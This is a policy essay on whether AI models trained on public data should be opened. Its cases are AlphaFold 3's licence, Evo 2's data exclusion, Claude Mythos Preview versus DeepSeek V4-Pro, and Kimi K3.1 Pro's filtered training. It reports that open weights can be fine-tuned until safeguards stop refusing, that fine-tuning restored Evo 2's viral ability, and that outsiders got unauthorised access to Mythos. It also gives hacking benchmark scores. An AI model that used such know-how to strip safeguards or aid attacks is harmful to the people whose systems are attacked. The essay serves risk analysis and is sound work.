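In the past, developers rarely tried to exclude copyleft code from their training data. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that, among the popular code models it examined, only InCoder's developers had made an effort to avoid it. The others may have expected to win on fair use, or may not have thought about the licences. An explicit duty to publish the model would give developers a stronger reason to filter out copyleft code. They could also train on AI-written replacements, such as the new version of Chardet, if courts decide that such rewrites are independent of the original.

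Compliance would be easiest for developers who are already open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a newer version of the Swiss public model. Its developers published the weights and training code and identified every dataset they used, so they could meet most of the CCAI licence's disclosure requirements with little extra work. But they might still have to exclude CCAI-licensed code from their training data to keep their permissive licence.

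### inno3's note for models inside programs

inno3 has drafted a narrower measure for models that someone distributes as part of a copyleft program. Take a photo editor under the GPL with a built-in model that removes the background from a picture. If the editor does not work as intended without the model, inno3 treats the weights as part of the program, whatever data the model learned from.

Anyone who distributes the editor would then have to supply the model's weights, architecture, training code and settings, and instructions for retraining the model and putting it back into the program. They would also have to provide the training data where the law permits, or enough detail for a skilled person to assemble an equivalent dataset. The duty would not cover a separate model stored on the same disk, or one that the editor reaches through a public online service.

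This design avoids the problem of fair use. The distributor needs permission under the GPL to copy the photo editor, so the licence applies even if training the model was lawful. A court also does not have to decide whether the model derives from its training data.

Copyright holders would attach the measure to their program as a note explaining how they interpret the existing licence. inno3 compares it to a note in the Linux kernel saying that ordinary programs making normal requests to the kernel are not derivative works. Companies have relied on that note for about thirty years, though no court has tested it. inno3 accepts that a judge could disagree with its own note, but thinks the note would make it harder for a company to claim that it had misunderstood the licence.

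The comparison with Linux is not very reassuring. The kernel's developers told others that they owed nothing, and a judge would be reluctant to let the developers go back on that. inno3 is telling people in its note that they owe more than they may have thought. Copyright holders cannot create a duty merely by announcing that their licence already contains it, and under the note's own terms the licence prevails if the two conflict. The note's legal value therefore depends on whether a judge would find that duty in the GPL without it.

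The note would put few dangerous models into circulation, because it applies only to people who already distribute a model. But it would give recipients the means to retrain the model, and it would make use restrictions hard to keep. If the program's licence forbids further restrictions, as the GPL does, inno3 counts contractual barriers to using or sharing the model as a breach.

Companies could avoid the note quite easily by moving the model to an online service. They could also build on someone else's pretrained model, and would then only have to identify it and document their own changes. inno3 published the current draft, version 1.1, in June 2026 after comments from the FSFE's legal network and the Free Software Foundation. It plans a trial with Hermine, a tool for checking licence compliance, but Hermine does not yet contain a model.

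### Reproducibility as a successor to copyleft

Hatta would replace share-alike terms with a technical standard. Hatta thinks copyleft mattered most for keeping a program tied to its source code, so that users could study the source and know what they were running. Publishing a model's data and code does not achieve this, because the finished weights also depend on the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the type of processor.

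Hatta proposes that developers make their models reproducible, meaning that anyone who starts from the declared inputs gets weights that are identical bit for bit. Debian, a free operating system, already tries to do this with its programs. If an intruder adds a back door on the computer that builds a program, an outsider who builds the program from the published source will get a different file and notice the tampering.

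Under the CCAI licence, a developer could publish an incomplete list of training data, and outsiders would have trouble proving that anything was missing. A promise of exact reproducibility would fill this gap, because outsiders could retrain the model from the list and check whether the weights matched.

Some models can be reproduced exactly. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues, who reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. One obstacle is that computers round their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Processors that share the work of training may add them in a different order each time. Developers can control this on a particular machine, but PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, does not generally guarantee identical results on different types of processor. Cost is a larger obstacle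 for big models, because a full check means repeating the training run.

Hatta's case for replacing copyleft relies partly on AI making it cheap to rewrite programs and escape their licences. In *Malus*, Meeker is unconvinced that AI code generation will end open source. The article responds to a spoof website that advertised "Clean Room as a Service", which offered independent rewrites of open-source programs on demand. Meeker accepts some of the facts behind the warnings but points out that people also predicted the end of open source when online services and cryptocurrencies arrived. Copyleft could survive for projects whose users value the community that maintains the code, since a company that rewrites a program has to maintain the new version itself.

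A developer who wanted to keep a model closed could also ignore reproducibility unless a law, a funder or a large customer demanded it. If a developer published everything needed to rebuild a dangerous model, withholding the weights would give little protection against a government or a wealthy criminal group. An auditor could instead repeat the training in a secure facility and report only whether the weights matched. This would expose false claims about the training data without releasing the model, but the public would not gain the freedom to run or change it.

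## AlphaFold 3 and the public protein database

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of biological molecules. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of molecular structures that scientists have been filling for more than fifty years, largely with public money. A single code repository adds very little to a large coding model, so its author has a weak claim to the whole model. The PDB contributed far more to AlphaFold 3. If public funding of data can ever justify a duty to open a model, it should justify opening AlphaFold 3.

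### How AlphaFold 3 learned from the archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, introduced in 2020, predicted the shapes of single proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts how several molecules fit together, such as a protein bound to DNA or a drug bound to a protein.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes how the model works. The user enters the sequence of each protein or strand of DNA and the chemical formula of any smaller molecule. The program looks up related sequences from other organisms, which give clues to the shape, and a neural network estimates how each part of the complex relates to every other part. The model then starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them, over many steps, into a likely structure.

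AlphaFold 3 learned this last step mainly from the PDB. The developers took known structures from the archive, displaced the atoms at random and trained the model to put them back. They used no structures released after 30 September 2021. They also trained it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, because AlphaFold 3 tended to predict orderly shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

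The archive also supplied the test structures. In one test, a version of the model trained only on older data had to place small molecules on proteins in 428 structures released in 2021 or later. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*, reports that AlphaFold 3 was right for 76 per cent of interactions with small molecules, against 52 per cent for the best earlier software. For interactions with DNA, the figures were 65 and 28 per cent.

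### Why the archive cannot ask for anything back

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) dates from 1971 and now holds more than 210,000 structures. Governments and charities paid for nearly all of the research behind them, and replacing the collection would cost more than $13 billion by a conservative estimate. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024), working out one structure by experiment can take as long as a PhD and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

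The archive's managers, an international partnership called wwPDB, placed the data under the CC0 public domain dedication in August 2021. Under CC0, an owner gives up copyright as far as the law allows. wwPDB's *PDB adopts a standard Creative Commons open source license* (2021) confirms that commercial users may use the data freely, and wwPDB's *Usage Policy* encourages them to credit the scientists who produced the data but does not require it. A developer can therefore train a closed model on the whole archive with no obligation to give anything in return.

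Share-alike terms might not have changed this, because the positions of atoms in a molecule are measured facts, which copyright does not protect. The European database right might cover the collection, however.

The argument that taxpayers should not pay twice also has a weakness here, because the funders paid for an archive that everyone could use. Drug companies have long used it to develop patented medicines without giving the patents to the public. wwPDB also cannot easily say that it failed to foresee how AI developers would use the data, because it adopted CC0 months after AlphaFold 2 had shown how much a company could achieve with it.

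A supporter of openness could reply that wwPDB wanted to keep the data available and never meant to endorse closed models. That is a reason for funders to set different terms for future structures. Those terms could not apply to structures already released, because CC0 is irrevocable. They would also burden the academics and small companies that the archive serves.

In return, the public has free access to more than 260 million predicted structures in Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. Scientists can look up a protein there without running a model, but they cannot use the database to test how a new drug would bind to that protein.

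### The scientists' letter to Nature

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the program's code. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, and researchers could use the model for non-commercial research through a free website. The website allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not use it to test drugs they were designing.

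Ten scientists objected in an open letter to the journal, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues' *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They made three main complaints:

- Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.
- The limits on the website prevented other scientists from checking the paper's claims or using the model on a large scale.
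- Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months.

The letter accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that a company that wants the prestige of a scientific paper should let others reproduce the results. It did not mention who had paid for the PDB. Its argument was more practical than one based on public funding, because *Nature* already had a policy on sharing code and could have refused to publish the paper.

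More than 650 people had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. Google DeepMind raised the daily limit to 20 predictions and promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, after considering factors such as biosecurity, and asks for alternatives such as pseudocode. A later editorial added that private companies fund most of the world's research and often don't publish it, so journals should encourage them to submit their work. Critics quoted in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* replied that *Nature* was holding academics to a stricter standard than companies.

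Google DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024 and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the release covered only the code for running the model. Academics could now make as many predictions as their computers allowed and test molecules of their own. Scientists at Moderna, Genentech and GSK had also signed the letter, but the terms barred them from using the weights for their companies' work.

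### What the licence allows

The terms differ for each part of AlphaFold 3:

| Part | Who can use it | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website | Anyone doing non-commercial work | Limited choice of molecules |
| Code for running the model | Anyone | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Weights | Staff of non-commercial organisations that Google approves | No commercial use and no sharing outside the organisation |
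| Predictions made with the weights | Anyone doing non-commercial work | No training of similar models, and the same terms for later recipients |
| Code for training the model | Nobody outside the companies | Not released |

The code for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* was at first under a Creative Commons licence that forbade commercial use. Its repository now lists the licence as Apache 2.0, but a company still cannot do much with the code unless it has its own weights.

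Applicants for the weights of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 fill in a form with their name, country and organisation. Google can refuse anyone, and it puts a unique identifier in each file so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. The identifier may deter a university researcher from sharing the weights, but it does not stop others from running a leaked copy.

Anyone who publishes a prediction must tell readers that Google's terms still apply to it. This flow-down clause is meant to stop a competitor from collecting published predictions and training a rival model on them. Such data can be useful, as the developers showed by using predictions from an earlier model, which they were free to do because it was their own. Google may train on everything in the PDB, but it forbids others to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of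 Use*, which cover a model that interprets DNA, ban training on the model's output more broadly.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Google DeepMind says it consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold models, in fields including biosecurity. Kahn reports that John Jumper, who led the scientific team, said the companies had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons. Kahn also notes that using the model takes a good knowledge of biology, and that someone would still have to make any molecule in a laboratory.

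If the added risk was so small, it does little to explain why the companies withheld the code. Their commercial reason was clearer. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told *Nature*'s reporters that the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, points out that *Nature*'s editor raised biosecurity, and that Google DeepMind never gave it as the reason for withholding the code.

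The company had been more direct about an earlier model, AlphaMissense, which predicts whether small genetic changes cause disease. In 2023 it published the code but withheld parts of the model, saying it did so to prevent unsafe uses.

The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 also fit a commercial purpose better than a safety one. They exclude a drug company looking for a malaria treatment, while a university can obtain the weights even if it studies dangerous pathogens. Checking applicants' identities might discourage some misuse, and the experts may have been more comfortable with a website than with published weights. But a developer that mainly feared bioweapons would presumably ask what applicants intended to study, as well as whether they worked for a company.

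Under any law with a safety exemption, a regulator would need to see the risk assessment to tell a safety measure from a commercial restriction.

### The open reproductions

Other developers did not wait for Google DeepMind's permission. They had the same public archive and a detailed description of the method, and they began to build their own versions:

| Model | Developer | First release | Licence |
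| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | MIT |
| OpenFold3 | A consortium of academics and companies | October 2025, as a preview | Apache 2.0 |

All three licences now allow commercial use, so a drug company that cannot get AlphaFold 3's weights can use any of these models instead. Chai-1 appeared four months after the *Nature* paper and two months before Google DeepMind released any code. Its developers reported that it scored 77 per cent on the small-molecule test, one point above AlphaFold 3. That is only one test, but by February 2026 open models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3 overall, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. Boltz-2, released in 2025, could also predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

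The ban on training with AlphaFold 3's predictions could not stop developers from training their own models on the PDB itself, which was as freely available to them under CC0 as it had been to Google DeepMind. If the PDB had required every model trained on its data to be open, Google DeepMind might have released AlphaFold 3 openly a few months earlier, or might have decided not to publish the method at all.

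On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced its next system, IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report with little information about how it works. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit proteins. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose group at Columbia University had started reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its pseudocode in 2024, called IsoDDE a major advance but said outsiders knew nothing of the details.

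Scientists disagree about whether private data explain the improvement. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic Labs had tried to obtain drug companies' unpublished structures, and that nobody outside the company knew how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, thought private data were not essential and open models could still improve a great deal using public data. If Corso is right, IsoDDE's lead may also be temporary. Work on open models continues. Toolome's *OpenDDE* lists another Apache-licensed model for the same kind of task, which appeared in July 2026. When Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team, the computational biologist John Moult expected little effect because other groups were now doing the work, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026).

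Keeping AlphaFold 3's weights private gave its owners a lead of only months. A similar delay for a dangerous model could still help if people used it to prepare defences, but it would not stop capable groups from eventually gaining the ability.

The delay would probably be longer in most other areas of biology, because a model trained on a developer's own rare data is much harder to copy. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which discusses a report by the US National Academies, explains that good datasets are scarce outside a few fields such as protein sequences and structures.

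### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Some developers try to make a model safe to publish by leaving hazardous data out of its training. Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained on DNA the way a language model is trained on text. Its developers published the weights, code and training data, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training. As a result, the model performs poorly on those viruses.

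Leaving an ability out of the released model has an advantage over a use restriction, because a user who ignores the licence still does not get that ability. It also lets the developer open the rest of the model to everyone, including companies.

A developer can leave viral data out of training, but someone else can add it later. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) warns that third parties can fine-tune a published model on viral data that remain online. Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, so an attacker may have to do only part of the work despite the developer's caution. In 2025 James Black and colleagues tested this on Evo 2 and found that fine-tuning restored some of its ability with human viruses.

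Partial recovery means that a developer cannot treat the omission as permanent. A safety assessment of an open biological model should therefore consider what the model could do after fine-tuning, as well as what it can do at release. Partial recovery does not mean that the model could help someone make a weapon. A model can become better at predicting a virus's genetic sequence without being able to design a working virus, and a person would still need laboratory skills and equipment.

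Developers also have to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance yet on which data pose meaningful risks, and that some leading developers were voluntarily excluding viral data. Excluding too much makes a model less useful for developing vaccines and treatments.

### Proposals to control the data

Several researchers, including Pannu and Black, now want to control the most hazardous data at the source. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by how much they could add to a model's dangerous abilities. The proposal follows a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, where more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent uses of AI such as developing bioweapons. The meeting marked fifty years since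 biologists met there to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, recommends that governments and research funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data, and that governments review the restrictions regularly. Almost all biological data would stay open, so the PDB as a whole would remain public. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the restricted data, but that nobody should post them for anonymous download.

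*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes a related proposal for the models. It proposes matching the level of access to a tool's risk and checking whether users have a legitimate purpose. Google already uses a form to check the affiliations of AlphaFold 3 applicants, but under NTI's framework, providers would use such checks for safety and could oversee how people use the tool.

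Controls on data would make Evo 2's approach more durable, since an attacker could not easily get the data its developers left out. They would work best for data that scientists have not yet published because, like published model weights, a viral genome that thousands of laboratories have downloaded cannot be recalled.

Data access controls could also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed data levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine developers around the world began work within days. Under a control system, officials would need to approve researchers before an emergency or be able to lift restrictions very quickly, and they would have to include laboratories in poorer countries that they might not know.

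A duty to open models would have to allow for these controls. If a law required developers to publish all their training data, a university with lawful access to restricted pathogen data could not legally train a model on it. The Open Source AI Definition would avoid this conflict because it lets developers describe the data instead of publishing it, but it also requires them to release the weights, which could give anyone the abilities that the data controls were meant to contain.

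## Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro: restricted and open release in one month

In April 2026 two developers made opposite decisions about releasing language models with some ability to hack. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected organisations use it, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 24 April the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro for anyone to download. Anthropic gave a specific safety reason that outside testers could examine, whereas Google DeepMind's reasons for withholding AlphaFold 3 looked mainly commercial.

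### The terms of each release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview. All of them were to look for and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners use the model through a hosted service and do not hold its weights.

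Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video-encoding program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in these examples by the time Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw to attackers.

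According to the model card from DeepSeek (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, because it directs each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The MIT licence covers the weights and the accompanying code. DeepSeek trained the model on freely accessible information from the internet and data licensed from other companies. A duty to open models trained on public data would therefore have applied to V4-Pro, but DeepSeek published the weights without being required to. The card describes the training data only in general terms, which would not satisfy the Open Source AI Definition.

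| | Claude Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| Size | Not disclosed | 1.6 trillion weights |
| First users | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anyone |
| Weights | Anthropic keeps them | Anyone can download them |
| Permitted use | Finding and repairing flaws | Anything the MIT licence allows, which is almost everything |

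### What the models could do

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

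In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), V4-Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

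That estimate comes from a statistical method designed for school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates ability and difficulty from results in five fields, including hacking, and converts them to a scale on which each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than 90 per cent of the tasks on which V4-Pro has an even chance.

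AISI and CAISI used different exercises, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both tested Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent on CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 32 per cent for V4-Pro. On AISI's simulated network, it completed 16 steps, while Mythos Preview completed 22. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview also outscored Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a test based on past vulnerabilities, by 83.1 per cent to 66.6. The model Anthropic withheld was therefore much better at hacking than the one DeepSeek published.

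### Why a developer cannot undo a release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. Deleting the original page leaves copies on private disks and other websites. Developers of ordinary software can partly fix mistakes after release, because users install updates to protect themselves. But someone who wants to attack other people with a model has no reason to switch from a useful version to a safer one. DeepSeek later replaced its April preview with an official version, which appears in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, but anyone who kept the April weights can still run them.

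Publishing weights also removes many safeguards. The provider's filters and account bans no longer apply, and a user can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this fine-tuning quick and easy.

Some open models will try to write exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw, without any alteration. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits.

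Nobody monitors what a private user does with downloaded weights, so nobody can warn a hospital that an attacker is using them to look for ways into its network. DeepSeek's terms of service apply to its hosted version, but people who download the weights have to follow only the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use.

The main remaining obstacle is hardware. V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per weight. That would fill the memory of about twelve Nvidia H200 processors, which attackers can rent by the hour.

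### Marginal risk

The harm that matters in a release decision is the marginal risk, meaning the harm the release adds to what existing tools make possible. Suppose criminals attack 100 hospitals a year and break into 10. With a newly published model, they would break into 12. The marginal risk is two more break-ins a year, even if the criminals used the model in all 12. If they could already download an equally good model, the marginal risk would be close to zero.

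The comparison changes with each release. Suppose there are 10 break-ins to start with, and ten developers each publish a model that adds two. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the total to 30.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and distinguished between writing exploits and finding flaws. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview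 and that several tests were too easy to show a difference. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.5's weights private and its safeguards in place, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what would follow an open release.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations whose software was searched with Mythos Preview, serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

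An open release of Mythos Preview would therefore have helped attackers most with turning a known flaw into a working attack. Attackers often learn of a flaw when its patch is announced, and companies can take weeks to install it. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like these became widely available, companies would have to install patches much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

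Marginal risk also depends on who the attackers are. A government with a large hacking agency already employs people who can write exploits, so a published model adds less to its abilities than to those of a small criminal group. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a November study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covers malicious groups outside government and why policy has not kept pace with the technology. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) set out to examine whether existing arms-control agreements could help. Many of those agreements depend on controlling materials or inspecting sites, and neither works well for a file that people can copy.

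V4-Pro probably carried a much smaller marginal risk. On CAISI's hacking test, it only matched GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model that was already available, although V4-Pro could be used without monitoring. Kimi K3 was stronger but still clearly limited. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it was more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models but solved none of the firm's hardest challenges. In the government tests, it achieved full control in none of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the best closed models did so in 20. But it did capture AISI's simulated network in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

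### What a duty to publish would have required

Suppose the law had required every developer who trains on public data to publish the resulting weights, with no exception for dangerous models. It would almost certainly have covered Mythos Preview, since large language models generally learn from public text and code. Anthropic's obligations would then have depended on when the duty began, as with the Contextual Copyleft AI licence.

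If the duty began when a developer distributed the weights, Anthropic could have complied without changing anything it did. Version 3 of the GPL even lets a company give a program to a cloud provider that runs it only on the company's behalf.

A duty modelled on the Affero GPL would have begun when the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing started to use the hosted model. Each could have demanded the weights, and any one of them could have published its copy. To keep the model from attackers lawfully, Anthropic would have had to withhold it from defenders too.

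A duty to release the weights as soon as training ended would have been the most dangerous. Anthropic spent several weeks searching for flaws before it announced the model, and attackers with the weights could have searched at the same time, while the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were still unpatched.

An unconditional duty would also have prevented Anthropic from widening access in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its most capable models, and security professionals can apply for them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening a model only when there is "credible evidence" that people can effectively reduce its risks, which is nearly the opposite of an unconditional duty. This rule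 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, and a legislature could combine it with a duty to publish once the evidence exists.

### How much time a restriction gives defenders

A restriction that lasts only until open models catch up can still be useful if defenders use the time to make repairs. Suppose that defenders get a restricted model today and need D months to repair the systems it could attack. An open model with the same ability appears after L months. Attackers can then use it against unrepaired systems for

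max(0, D − L) months.

If defenders need 12 months (D) and the open model appears after 4 (L), the exposure lasts 8 months. If defenders need only 3 months, they finish before the open model appears and there is no exposure. Compulsory release gives attackers the model at once, so L is zero and the exposure lasts for all of D.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. It based this on GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 (released in February) on short exercises and Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) on simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. It warned that the smaller gap gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance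 from just four months ago*.

| Months defenders need (D) | Exposure if L is 4 | Exposure if L is 7 | Exposure under compulsory release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| 24 | 20 | 17 | 24 |

Compulsory release adds D or L months of exposure, whichever is shorter. On AISI's estimate, that is at most 7 months, however long the repairs take. Restriction is most effective when defenders are quick, because it can then eliminate the exposure. Anthropic thinks defending the world's software "might take years", in which case keeping the model closed would remove only a modest part of the exposure.

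L may have been unusual for Mythos Preview. An ordinary lag of 4 to 7 months would have let open models match it between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit writing, so open developers who kept to the trend could have needed up to 14 months to match it. Aspen Digital quotes the security-testing company XBOW as saying that GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos but would have been "if it had been released half a year earlier", which suggests that a remarkable ability quickly becomes ordinary.

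The formula treats D as a single number, but a browser can update itself in days, while a hospital may run an old scanner for ten years without any repair. Repairs also depend on volunteers. Uren reports that in July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and that AI tools had probably found them. Each new model may discover flaws that the last one missed, so more repairs may be needed before the earlier ones are finished.

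More importantly, the formula assumes that release does not change D, but an open model would also help defenders who were not invited to join Project Glasswing. If D is 12 months under restricted release and L is 4, open release would reduce the exposure only if the extra defenders cut D to less than 8 months. If L is 7, they would have to cut it to less than 5. Such a reduction seems unlikely for systems that are slow to repair because nobody has installed an available update, but more plausible for open-source programs that nobody has checked.

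The formula also leaves out the number of attacks in each month. A month in which a few skilled groups have the model is less dangerous than one in which thousands of criminals do. The restriction may also fail before L months have passed. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, notes that members of a Discord chat group gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic's test was at its most limited. A provider can close such a breach but can't undo attacks carried out before then.

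### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to publish a strong model without giving attackers a better hacking tool than they could already download. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and scheduled the release of the weights for 4 November. Moonshot describes the model as its most capable in the class of about 3 trillion weights, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

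*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting flaws as it received more training, though nobody had set out to make it a hacking tool. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

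Moonshot then compared the result with a version it had trained without the removal. Each task in its test concerned a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The program's usual defences stayed on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models as well:

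| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and filtering reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so it did not make the model harmless.

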